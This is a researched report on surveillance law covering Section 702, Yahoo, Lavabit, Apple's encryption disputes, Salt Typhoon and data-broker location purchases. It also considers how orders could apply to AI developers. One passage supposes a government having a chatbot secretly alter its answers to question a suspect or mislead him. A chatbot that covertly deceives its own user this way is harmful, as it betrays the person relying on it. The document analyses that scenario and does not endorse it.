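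The company then delivers the account's communications. If a professor in Ohio has been emailing the diplomat, those emails also go into the government's database. The agencies call this incidental collection. An analyst can later search that database for the professor's name without a warrant. Congress has argued about these searches more than any other step in the process.

### PRISM, Upstream and the claim of direct access

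The NSA collects communications under Section 702 in two ways. Under PRISM, the government sends selectors, such as email addresses, to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which hand over messages to and from those accounts. Under Upstream, the companies that run the internet's main cables help the NSA pick out messages in transit. In a 2011 opinion, Judge John Bates of the FISC wrote that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9% of them through Upstream.

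Upstream caused more legal trouble despite its smaller share. It collected messages that only mentioned a selector, and sometimes a whole bundle of messages because one of them matched. Bates found that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and held that its rules for handling them violated the Fourth Amendment. The agency tightened the rules, and in 2017 it stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target. In 2024, Congress prohibited it from resuming the practice.

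The public first heard of PRISM on June 6, 2013, from slides that Edward Snowden leaked. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. The Washington Post therefore reported that the NSA and FBI were tapping directly into the companies' central servers. The companies denied this, and the Post soon softened its account.

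The evidence since then supports the companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's separate 2014 report on Section 702 describes a process in which the government sends a selector and the company is compelled to supply the messages. Google said it usually delivered data by secure file transfer or in person. The slide contrasted PRISM with collection from cables, so "directly" probably meant from the company rather than from the network.

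The correction matters because a company that retrieves the data itself can count the accounts, notice an unusual demand and go to court. It usually cannot judge whether a target is worth watching, because the government does not share the analyst's reasons.

### The links between data centres

The NSA also obtained data from Google and Yahoo without asking them. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private cables connecting the two companies' data centres outside the United States. The companies often left users' data unencrypted as they copied it between these centres, because they thought of the links as internal. According to one document, the programme, called MUSCULAR, had sent more than 181 million new records to NSA headquarters in 30 days. Some contained only metadata, while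 others included text, audio or video.

The agencies served no directive for this data, so the companies had nothing to review or refuse. Because the tapping took place abroad, it fell under an executive order and did not need FISC approval. The NSA denied using the order to get around FISA's limits and said it sought only valid foreign intelligence targets. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged, and both companies encrypted the links.

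### Yahoo's refusal in 2007

Yahoo's challenge is the best-documented case of a company fighting an intelligence directive. Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act in November 2007 and refused to comply, arguing that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant. The government asked the FISC to compel it, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled against Yahoo in April 2008.

Yahoo appealed and wanted to delay complying during the appeal. The government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that minimum, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $446 million after eight. Yahoo began complying in May.

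The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the directives that August. It held that the government did not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and that its safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. The court published a censored opinion in January 2009 without naming the company. The public learned in 2013 that the company was Yahoo, and learned about the fines in 2014.

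Yahoo's resistance delayed the collection by about six months and set a precedent against every other provider. None of those providers could have known enough about the case to support Yahoo in court. A smaller company would have had even less reason to resist.

In the same decision, the FISC held that it could still enforce directives the government had served before the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, because the law's transition rules kept those directives in force. The Congressional Research Service cites this ruling in its analysis of what companies must do now that Section 702 has lapsed.

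### The scan of all incoming Yahoo mail

In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software the previous year to search all incoming email, across hundreds of millions of accounts, for particular characters on behalf of US intelligence. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to obey the government's demand rather than fight it in court, and did not involve the security team. The team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security, Alex Stamos, left soon afterwards.

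Officials told the New York Times that the government was looking for a digital signature that a state-sponsored terrorist group used in its messages, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which did not rule out that the scanning had existed in 2015. Google, Microsoft and others said they had never done anything similar.

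Reuters and the Times differed over the legal basis for the scan. Reuters reported a classified directive, while officials told the Times it was an individual order from the FISC, under the part of FISA that requires probable cause. If the officials were right, the lapse of Section 702 would not prevent another such scan.

The government demanded one group's messages, and Yahoo searched every user's incoming mail to find them. The search worked like the reverse searches that police have asked Google to run, but nobody outside the government and Yahoo could challenge it. An agency could ask an AI developer to adapt its misuse filters for a similar search.

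### Targets and searches in 2025

The number of Section 702 targets has risen nearly every year since ODNI began publishing it, while FBI searches for Americans have fallen steeply:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center search terms for Americans | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

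ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows that two belong to the same user, so the number of people targeted may be somewhat lower. The number of people whose messages the agencies collect must be far higher, because every target writes to others. The agencies have long said they cannot practically estimate how many of those people are American.

Section 702 is therefore much broader than an ordinary wiretap, but it does not amount to monitoring the population of the United States or any other large country. Analysts select accounts one at a time, and ODNI says the law does not permit bulk collection. By comparison, the government had 606 targets in 2025 under the FISA provisions that require individual orders and probable cause.

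The FBI's *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) reports that 119,383 search terms were counted as concerning Americans in 2022. The later total of 7,413 is 94% lower. Each year in the count runs from December to November. A term is counted once no matter how many times agents use it, but if an agent runs 50 terms together and only one concerns an American, all 50 are counted. The FBI can search only a small part of the Section 702 database because it received data on about 3% of the targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

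### Documented misuse

Many legislators want a warrant requirement because of the FBI's record before 2022. In May 2023 the government released a FISC opinion that described searches with no proper foreign intelligence or criminal justification. The Washington Post put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000. Agents had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and for crime victims. One agent searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of those search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard.

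The FBI then changed its systems, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. Agents must now opt in to include Section 702 data in a search, and before searching for an American they must give a written reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. They can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The Justice Department audits every search for an American within 180 days. The FBI reports that 98.9% of the searches that it and the department reviewed complied with the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 total searches would have violated them.

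A secret ruling casts some doubt on these numbers. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reports that when the FISC renewed the programme in March 2026, the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools that agencies use to sift the data. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), relaying an article in WIRED, adds that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. If analysts left no record, the official totals may omit some uses of the filters that were effectively searches for Americans. Such omissions probably do not explain all of the large drop since 2022, but the published figures do not show how much activity moved to the filters.

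The government was supposed to review significant opinions for publication within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13, 2026. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6, and EPIC has sued for the opinion.

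### The government's case, and the dispute over warrants

Officials say that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence, relies on information collected under Section 702, according to NPR, as cited in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI says that 53% to 95% of its technical reporting on Russia, Iran, China, cyber threats and emerging technology comes from the programme, depending on the subject.

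These shares show that analysts use the data heavily, but not what they would have missed without it. The Oversight Board's 2014 report provides better evidence of that, finding that Section 702 had supplied the first lead to an unknown suspect or plot in about 30 terrorism cases the board examined. Section 702 also gave the NSA access to the courier's email that exposed the 2009 New York subway plot. The board did not credit the bulk telephone records with uncovering any plots.

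Most of that value comes from watching foreigners, so it does not settle whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. ODNI argues that a search collects nothing new and can quickly clear an innocent person or identify the victim of a foreign hacker. Supporters of a warrant reply that the government can collect without one only because its targets are foreigners, and that reading an American's messages should require the usual warrant. In 2023, three of the Oversight Board's five members recommended requiring court approval for such searches. The House rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

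The falling numbers have weakened the objection that requiring warrants would overwhelm the FBI. In 2025, agents used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person they were searching for, and many of those people would presumably consent to the search. Another 3,934 concerned the target or subject of an investigation, the group for whom probable cause is most likely to exist. Early leads are harder, because an agent may have good reason to search but nothing close to probable cause.

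A warrant rule would protect only Americans and permanent residents, so agents could still search for a German or Brazilian user without a warrant.

### Who counts as a provider since 2024

For its first 16 years, Section 702 reached telephone carriers, the two kinds of service that the Stored Communications Act covers, and other communication services with access to messages. In 2022 the FISC held that one unnamed company fell outside these categories, and the Court of Review agreed the next year. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre.

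Congress closed the gap in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted places that serve mainly as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, and the need for such exemptions suggests that the basic wording is broad. Critics including Wyden warned that the new definition could cover a landlord or a cleaning company with keys to a server room. The Justice Department promised to use the new category only for the type of company in the court case, but the promise is not in the statute, and a later administration could drop it.

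An AI developer would have trouble arguing that it falls outside this definition. If Pell and Salgado are right that chatbots are remote computing services, Section 702 already covered them before 2024. If a court disagreed, the new category would probably still apply, because the developer controls servers that store what people write and the emails and files they upload. None of the exceptions fits. A developer's best remaining argument might be that a prompt is not a communication, but the definition depends on what the equipment may be used for, and the same servers carry plenty of material that clearly counts as communications.

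An agency could use a foreigner's email address to find that person's chatbot account and direct the developer to hand over the chats. Automatic deletion after 30 days would do little to protect the target if the agency kept collecting new messages as they arrived. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has received a Section 702 directive. OpenAI reports national security demands in bands, and its band for the second half of 2025 means that at most 249 accounts were affected, fewer than one for every 1,400 Section 702 targets that year.

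That ceiling covers only demands served on OpenAI. Developers also rent computers from cloud companies, which may rent space in other firms' buildings. The 2024 definition lets the government approach any of these companies, including one that has physical access to the machines but no dealings with the users. Encryption could make such access much less useful, but if an agency did obtain users' chats this way, the developer might never find out. The Congressional Research Service notes that a pending Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and require warrants for searches.

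### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The 2024 law extended it for two years, and Congress then postponed the deadline to June 12, 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a motion to extend it failed in the Senate a week before that date, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in opposition. The programme had lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

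Collection continued because the transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and the March 2026 certification runs until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service says the FISC can still punish a company for disobeying a directive, and a company that obeys keeps its protection from lawsuits. The rules refer to directives "issued" under the old law, so it is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a company that had none before June 12. This might matter for a young AI developer.

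If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the agencies will generally need an individual FISC order for each target when they collect inside the United States. The court has 11 judges, and many current targets do not meet FISA's definition of a foreign agent, so the government would have to abandon most of them or find another method. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Surveillance on the President's authority alone would resemble the arrangement that exposed telephone companies to dozens of lawsuits after 2001.

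Supporters would prefer to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly, and expects any version passed next year to be "a very different 702". In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives. EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress not to add the programme to the defence bill without a proper debate. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

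As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and anoni.net still listed the question as open on December 4.

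## Orders to weaken products, and products designed to hold less data

Yahoo could search its users' mail for the government because it could read that mail. Some companies design their services so that they can't read what users store or send. Investigators who want that data have to get the company to change its product, and a change made to reach one suspect can weaken protection for every customer.

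### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 410,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for non-content data on one user. The government later revealed by mistake that the user was Edward Snowden. Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, could have collected the data but did not want to defeat his own encryption. He eventually offered to collect it himself for a fee, but prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time.

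Prosecutors obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private keys instead. The keys protected every user's connection to Lavabit, so anyone who had them and could tap the network could decrypt all of that traffic. Prosecutors promised that a filter would discard everything except the target's non-content data, and the judge accepted this. Levison handed over the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did two days later. He closed the company on August 8, and a gag order kept him from telling his customers why.

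The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014 but did not decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes every user. Levison had appeared without a lawyer at an early hearing and had not properly raised his main arguments before the trial judge, so the appeals court refused to consider them.

### Apple and the FBI

Apple had far more money and better lawyers when the FBI sought its help in 2016. Agents had an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. They had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the attacker's employer, but not the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed increasingly long delays between attempts.

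On February 16, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove both protections from that phone, so that the FBI could try every passcode by computer. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the government needed its help.

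Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the telephone company had used only equipment it already had, while Apple would have to create a tool it had deliberately never built. It also argued that forcing engineers to write and sign code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The government replied that the order covered a single phone, that Apple could keep the software on its own premises, and that a company should not be able to avoid a warrant through the way it designs its products.

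No court settled the dispute. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a separate drug case, reasoning that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. In the California case, the government had told the court that only Apple could help, but the day before the hearing, the FBI said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. The method worked, and the government dropped the case.

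### The British notices

British law goes further than the All Writs Act because it gives ministers an explicit power to demand technical changes. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a "technical capability notice" on a telecommunications operator, with approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice makes the company build and maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may have to remove encryption that it has applied. A notice can support either targeted or bulk warrants under the Act.

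In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups and photos and can decrypt them if it receives a valid demand. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold those keys. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing, the notice would let Apple access the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

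Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that February and took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. British users who already had the setting on will eventually have to turn it off. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. That could be true if the notice covered only Britain, but withdrawing the feature there would not have given the British government access to Americans' or Germans' encrypted backups.

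The United States objected to the wider demand. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued another order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

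The law prohibits a company from revealing that it has received a notice unless the Home Secretary permits it. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, quoted in the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), Britain let Apple brief the US Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff, but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

The Home Office tried to keep the existence of Apple's lawsuit secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The Home Office then argued that confirming that Apple had received a technical capability notice would damage national security. According to ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), Britain's information regulator let the Home Office give the same answer to a member of the public in February 2026. The tribunal rejected the argument on November 19, 2026, and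 stated that Apple had received a notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges inferred that the government had authorised some of the press briefings about the notice, so official confirmation would tell hostile states and criminals little. Keenan and Basri write that no British court had previously confirmed such an order against the government's wishes.

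The text of the notice is still secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

### Serious crime and the security objection

Governments say they are only trying to preserve a power that courts have always had. A British spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this account, the notice requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years. Encrypted backups can contain the only surviving evidence of child abuse or a planned attack, and a warrant for them is useless if the company has no key. Critics often reply that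 criminals would move to another service, though officials from Britain's GCHQ argued in 2018 that most would not.

The number of investigations that encryption blocks is harder to establish. For months, the FBI's main statistic was that it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in 2017. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the bureau had counted many of them more than once, and that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

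The security objection is that a company cannot build access for the police alone, because anyone who steals the keys or breaks into the access system can use it too. US telephone companies provide the best test of this argument because the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires them to make their networks wiretappable.

In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers stole call records and obtained private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers also copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Such information could reveal whom the United States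 is watching.

The public evidence does not support the claim, made in many accounts of the attack, that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) confirmed that the hackers had accessed these systems, but said they were not necessarily the entry point. At two of the companies, forensic analysis indicated that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment. They exploited known security flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order by the agency that regulates US telephone companies.

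Salt Typhoon therefore supports the narrower objection that the wiretap systems gave the hackers something especially valuable to find once inside, although they probably did not make the companies easier to enter. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Matt Blaze, who told Congress in April 2025 that an attack of this kind was "inevitable". Blaze recommended regular security testing and keeping wiretap functions switched off where no wiretap is active. Those measures would reduce the danger without ending lawful wiretaps.

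The US government has been slower to require companies to secure their networks than to require them to give it access. CISA commissioned a 2022 report that warned that national networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world", then withheld it for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). In January 2025 the FCC interpreted CALEA as requiring telephone companies to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. Under new leadership, it withdrew that interpretation in November, calling it legally wrong and ineffective, and relied on the companies' voluntary commitments instead. A bipartisan Senate bill would also make participation in its security framework voluntary, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

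The comparison with Apple has limits because Apple already holds keys for the many iCloud users who never turned on Advanced Data Protection. A British notice would therefore extend an existing risk rather than create a new one. But the people who turned it on probably include those with the most to lose from a breach, such as journalists and dissidents.

### What an order could require of an AI developer

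CALEA covers telephone companies, broadband providers and internet calling services that connect to the telephone network. It does not require an ordinary chatbot company to build a wiretap system, and it bars law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of the networks it does cover. Other laws allow some demands on AI developers, assuming that courts treat prompts as electronic communications:

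| Demand | What a statute clearly allows | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | US: preserving one account's existing records. UK: making telecommunications operators keep non-content data for up to 12 months | Making a developer log every future chat for the government |
| Copy one user's chats as they arrive | US: a judge's wiretap order, with technical help from the company | Whether the company must redesign a service it cannot read |
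| Flag a topic across all users | No public example | Whether a secret order like Yahoo's could cover a subject |
| Alter a model's answers for one user | US: nothing explicit. Australia: notices to modify a service | Whether modifying a service includes changing what a model writes |

A live wiretap is the most straightforward of these. The federal Wiretap Act requires companies to provide the technical help needed to intercept a target's communications "unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference" with the service. If a developer normally deletes some customers' chats immediately, a wiretap order could make it copy one of those customers' chats before deletion. The judge must find probable cause and decide that ordinary investigative methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous.

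Flagging a topic would require scanning every user's messages, as Yahoo did with email. But officials said Yahoo was searching for one terrorist group's messages. A request to report everyone who discusses a strike or a border crossing would have no comparable link to a suspect, and a judge might reject it as a general search. However, companies that already run misuse filters could hardly argue that they were unable to comply.

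If the government had a chatbot's answers altered, the chatbot would act as an undercover agent rather than a source of records. It might ask a suspect where he was on a certain night, or give deliberately wrong instructions to someone trying to build a weapon. The second use has an obvious appeal, and police already deceive suspects in person. But US wiretap and stored-data laws concern obtaining communications and contain no provision for changing a chatbot's replies. The government would probably have to use the All Writs Act, and the developer could make Apple's arguments about burden and compelled speech. The speech argument might be stronger here because the model's output is text that appears under the company's name.

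The FBI once wanted to listen to people in a car through its built-in emergency phone. In 2003, a federal appeals court agreed that the wiretap law could apply to the company running the system, but ruled against the FBI because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service. A chatbot that secretly gives one customer bad answers also fails to provide the service that customer wanted.

Australia's 2018 encryption law comes closest to allowing such an order. It lets agencies require a company to modify or substitute a service, and it applies to companies abroad whose online services have users in Australia. It forbids demands that create a "systemic weakness" in encryption or other protection, but permits some weaknesses aimed at a particular person. There is no public case of Australia or any other democracy using such a power to change a model's answers.

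### Designs that limit access

The main benefit of deleting user data quickly is that a company has less to hand over. But a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times case, and a wiretap can capture a prompt before the company deletes it.

When a language model runs on the user's own device, the company never receives the prompt. Google took a similar approach when it moved Location History to users' phones, and people can already run smaller language models on a laptop. The strongest models are too large for that, so users who need them have to send their text to a data centre. Police can also read data on a device if they seize and unlock it, as the FBI eventually did in the San Bernardino case. Automatic backups can copy the data to a company's servers, and a software update could in theory add a backdoor.

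End-to-end encryption protects messages between people because the server only has to deliver them. A chatbot's server has to process the text, so it needs the text in readable form. Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for large models. A chatbot company can encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds, but each new prompt is still readable while the model is answering.

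Confidential computing tries to close this gap by running the model in a sealed part of the server whose memory the operator cannot read. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software loaded there. The user's device checks that fingerprint against a published version and only then sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the sealed part can decrypt it.

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system based on similar principles that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. The servers discard each request after answering it, and Apple's staff cannot log in to them. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and users' devices send data only to servers running that software. An independent relay hides the user's IP address, which makes it hard to send one person's requests to a specially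 modified machine, as an order to alter one user's answers would require.

Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched the chatbot Confer in December 2025. The entire service uses confidential computing: it runs openly available models inside sealed hardware and encrypts saved conversations with keys from the user's devices. Police could still ask for any account and payment records Confer keeps.

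The protection depends on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge the fingerprints that users rely on, including for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack needs physical access to the server, which is a serious obstacle for most criminals but a smaller one for a government with jurisdiction over the data centre. The researchers did not test Apple's chips.

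A government could also order the company to publish weaker software. The public record of each version would make this difficult to hide, so a company under a secret order would have to expose the change, falsify the record or withdraw the product. Apple's response in Britain suggests that withdrawal is the most likely outcome. Users would then lose the protection, and the government would not have read any of their prompts.

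These designs also limit what safety monitoring can detect. A developer can run a misuse filter inside the sealed hardware, but a system that keeps no record of requests cannot detect attacks spread across many of them. Such attacks led Anthropic to keep traffic on its strongest models. If governments require that kind of detection, developers of the most capable models may have trouble offering them without being able to read users' requests.

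### Companies as surveillance intermediaries

In his 2018 article "Surveillance Intermediaries," the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who previously worked at the US Justice Department, uses the term for companies that stand between the state and its targets. He argues that they limit surveillance by going to court, insisting on formal procedure when the law would let them cooperate informally, and designing products that give them less to disclose. They also lobby for changes in the law. He thinks this can strengthen democratic oversight, because a company knows about demands the public cannot see and can bring them before judges and legislators.

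Apple's British case supports him. The tribunal would probably never have confirmed the notice if Apple had not had the money and motive to sue. Levison had the motive but lacked the money and time, and his customers' rights depended partly on what he failed to say at a hearing they did not know about.

The objection is that this leaves private firms to protect the public's rights, when their interests only sometimes match their users'. Encryption is a selling point for Apple, which earns most of its money from devices. A company that trains its models on chats, or depends on government contracts, has less reason to give up its own access to user data. The British government, arguing for more access, similarly objects that public safety should not be settled "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Rozenshtein also recognises that nobody elected these firms to decide how much surveillance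 a society should have.

Users can try to defend their interests, but secrecy puts them at a disadvantage. The rights groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim against the British notice after the press revealed it. At the hearing in September 2026, the tribunal excluded them from a private session that Apple could attend, and a lawyer appointed to assist the judges argued on their behalf.

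## Data that companies sell or volunteer

Government agencies also get user data without making a demand that a company could fight. They buy some on the open market, and companies hand over some on their own initiative.

### From a weather app to a government analyst

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways a user's location can leave a weather app that she has allowed to see it. The developer may have built in code from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. The code sends the broker her coordinates, in some cases even while the app is closed, and the broker pays the developer. Or the app may auction its advertising space. In the milliseconds before an advertisement appears, an exchange sends potential advertisers details that can include her coordinates, her IP address and her advertising ID, a number that lets them recognize her phone across apps. Advertisers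 that lose the auction can keep the data too.

Her record may then pass through several more companies. Gravy Analytics combined location data from many suppliers, its subsidiary Venntel sold it to public agencies, and Babel Street offered Venntel's data through a search tool called Locate X. An analyst using Locate X could draw a boundary on a map, list the phones that had been inside it, and follow each one backward and forward in time for weeks. Google did something similar for the police in *Chatrie*, but only after a magistrate signed a warrant.

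Venntel told agencies that it drew on more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day, an average of about 60 points per device. Carriers logged 101 points a day for the suspect in *Carpenter*, and Google's Location History could log about 720. Venntel's data therefore has more gaps, but GPS coordinates are much more precise than cell-site records.

These records contain an advertising ID instead of a name, which does little to hide a person's identity. Researchers found in 2013 that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million. An investigator for the company Atlas Privacy used a trial of Locate X to follow a phone from the jurors' car park at a New Jersey court to a home address.

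### Why agencies say they need no warrant

The agencies mainly argue that a purchase compels nobody. In *Carpenter*, the government had ordered carriers to produce records, whereas brokers sell data willingly. The agencies add that a foreign government could buy the same data. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel of outside advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, explains that intelligence agencies' rules count anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase" as publicly available. The agencies therefore regulate it less strictly than data they intercept or demand.

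The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications and computing providers may give the government, but a data broker is usually neither type of provider. The Act also does not stop a provider from selling non-content data to a private buyer, who can resell it to an agency.

ICE has also argued, in a legal memo that the ACLU obtained, that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it carries advertising IDs rather than names or phone numbers. This is the weakest argument, because agencies buy the data partly to find out who people are. Venntel promised in its marketing that customers could "pinpoint known associates". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in December 2024 that data from Gravy Analytics and Venntel "identifies individual consumers".

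### The documented buyers

Resch has used contracts, court disclosures and press reports to compile a list of government purchases. Most involve location data, but the FBI bought licences for a tool that searches social media and other open sources.

| Buyer | Purchase | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel contracts, 2019 and 2020 | More than $2 million |
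| CBP | Babel Street subscription, 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street contract, 2019 | More than $600,000 |
| FBI | 5,000 Babel Street licences, 2022 | Up to $27 million |
| ICE | PenLink tools, including one that tracks phones, 2025 | $2.3 million |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel licence, 2018, soon cancelled | $25,000 |
| Iowa Air National Guard unit | One year of Locate X | Just over $35,000 |

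Military intelligence buys location data too. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy this data. It kept data on phones in the United States in a separate database, which its staff had received permission to search five times in two and a half years. The NSA had a policy against buying Americans' location data, but Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*, said the nominee to lead the agency would not commit to keeping that policy.

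The FBI has changed its position. Its director told Congress in 2023 that the bureau had bought location data from internet advertising for a past project but no longer did. In March 2026, Wyden asked the current director, Kash Patel, to promise not to buy Americans' location data. According to FedScoop (2026), Patel replied under oath that the FBI uses "all tools" and buys "commercially available information". He did not explicitly mention location data, but The Washington Times (2026) and others took his answer as confirmation that the FBI buys it. Patel said the purchases had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton defended them, while Wyden said they violated the Fourth Amendment.

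Agencies can also buy data on flights, insurance claims and medical bills, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*.

### What official reviews found

In September 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules when they bought location data. Resch reports that CBP ran more than 55,000 searches in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, and that one ICE supplier logged more than 16,000. Some staff shared accounts, which made it harder to tell who had run a search. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers. The inspector general told CBP and ICE to stop using the data until they completed the required privacy assessments.

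Both agencies said they had stopped. ICE told reporters so in January 2024, but it signed the PenLink contract in the autumn of 2025.

The ODNI Senior Advisory Group had already reviewed the intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data in a January 2022 report. The government declassified it in June 2023. The group found that commercial data now includes sensitive information "on nearly everyone", which agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The agencies did not know how much of this data they held, and earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed. EPIC (2023) noted that the agencies also had no common position on how *Carpenter* affected purchases.

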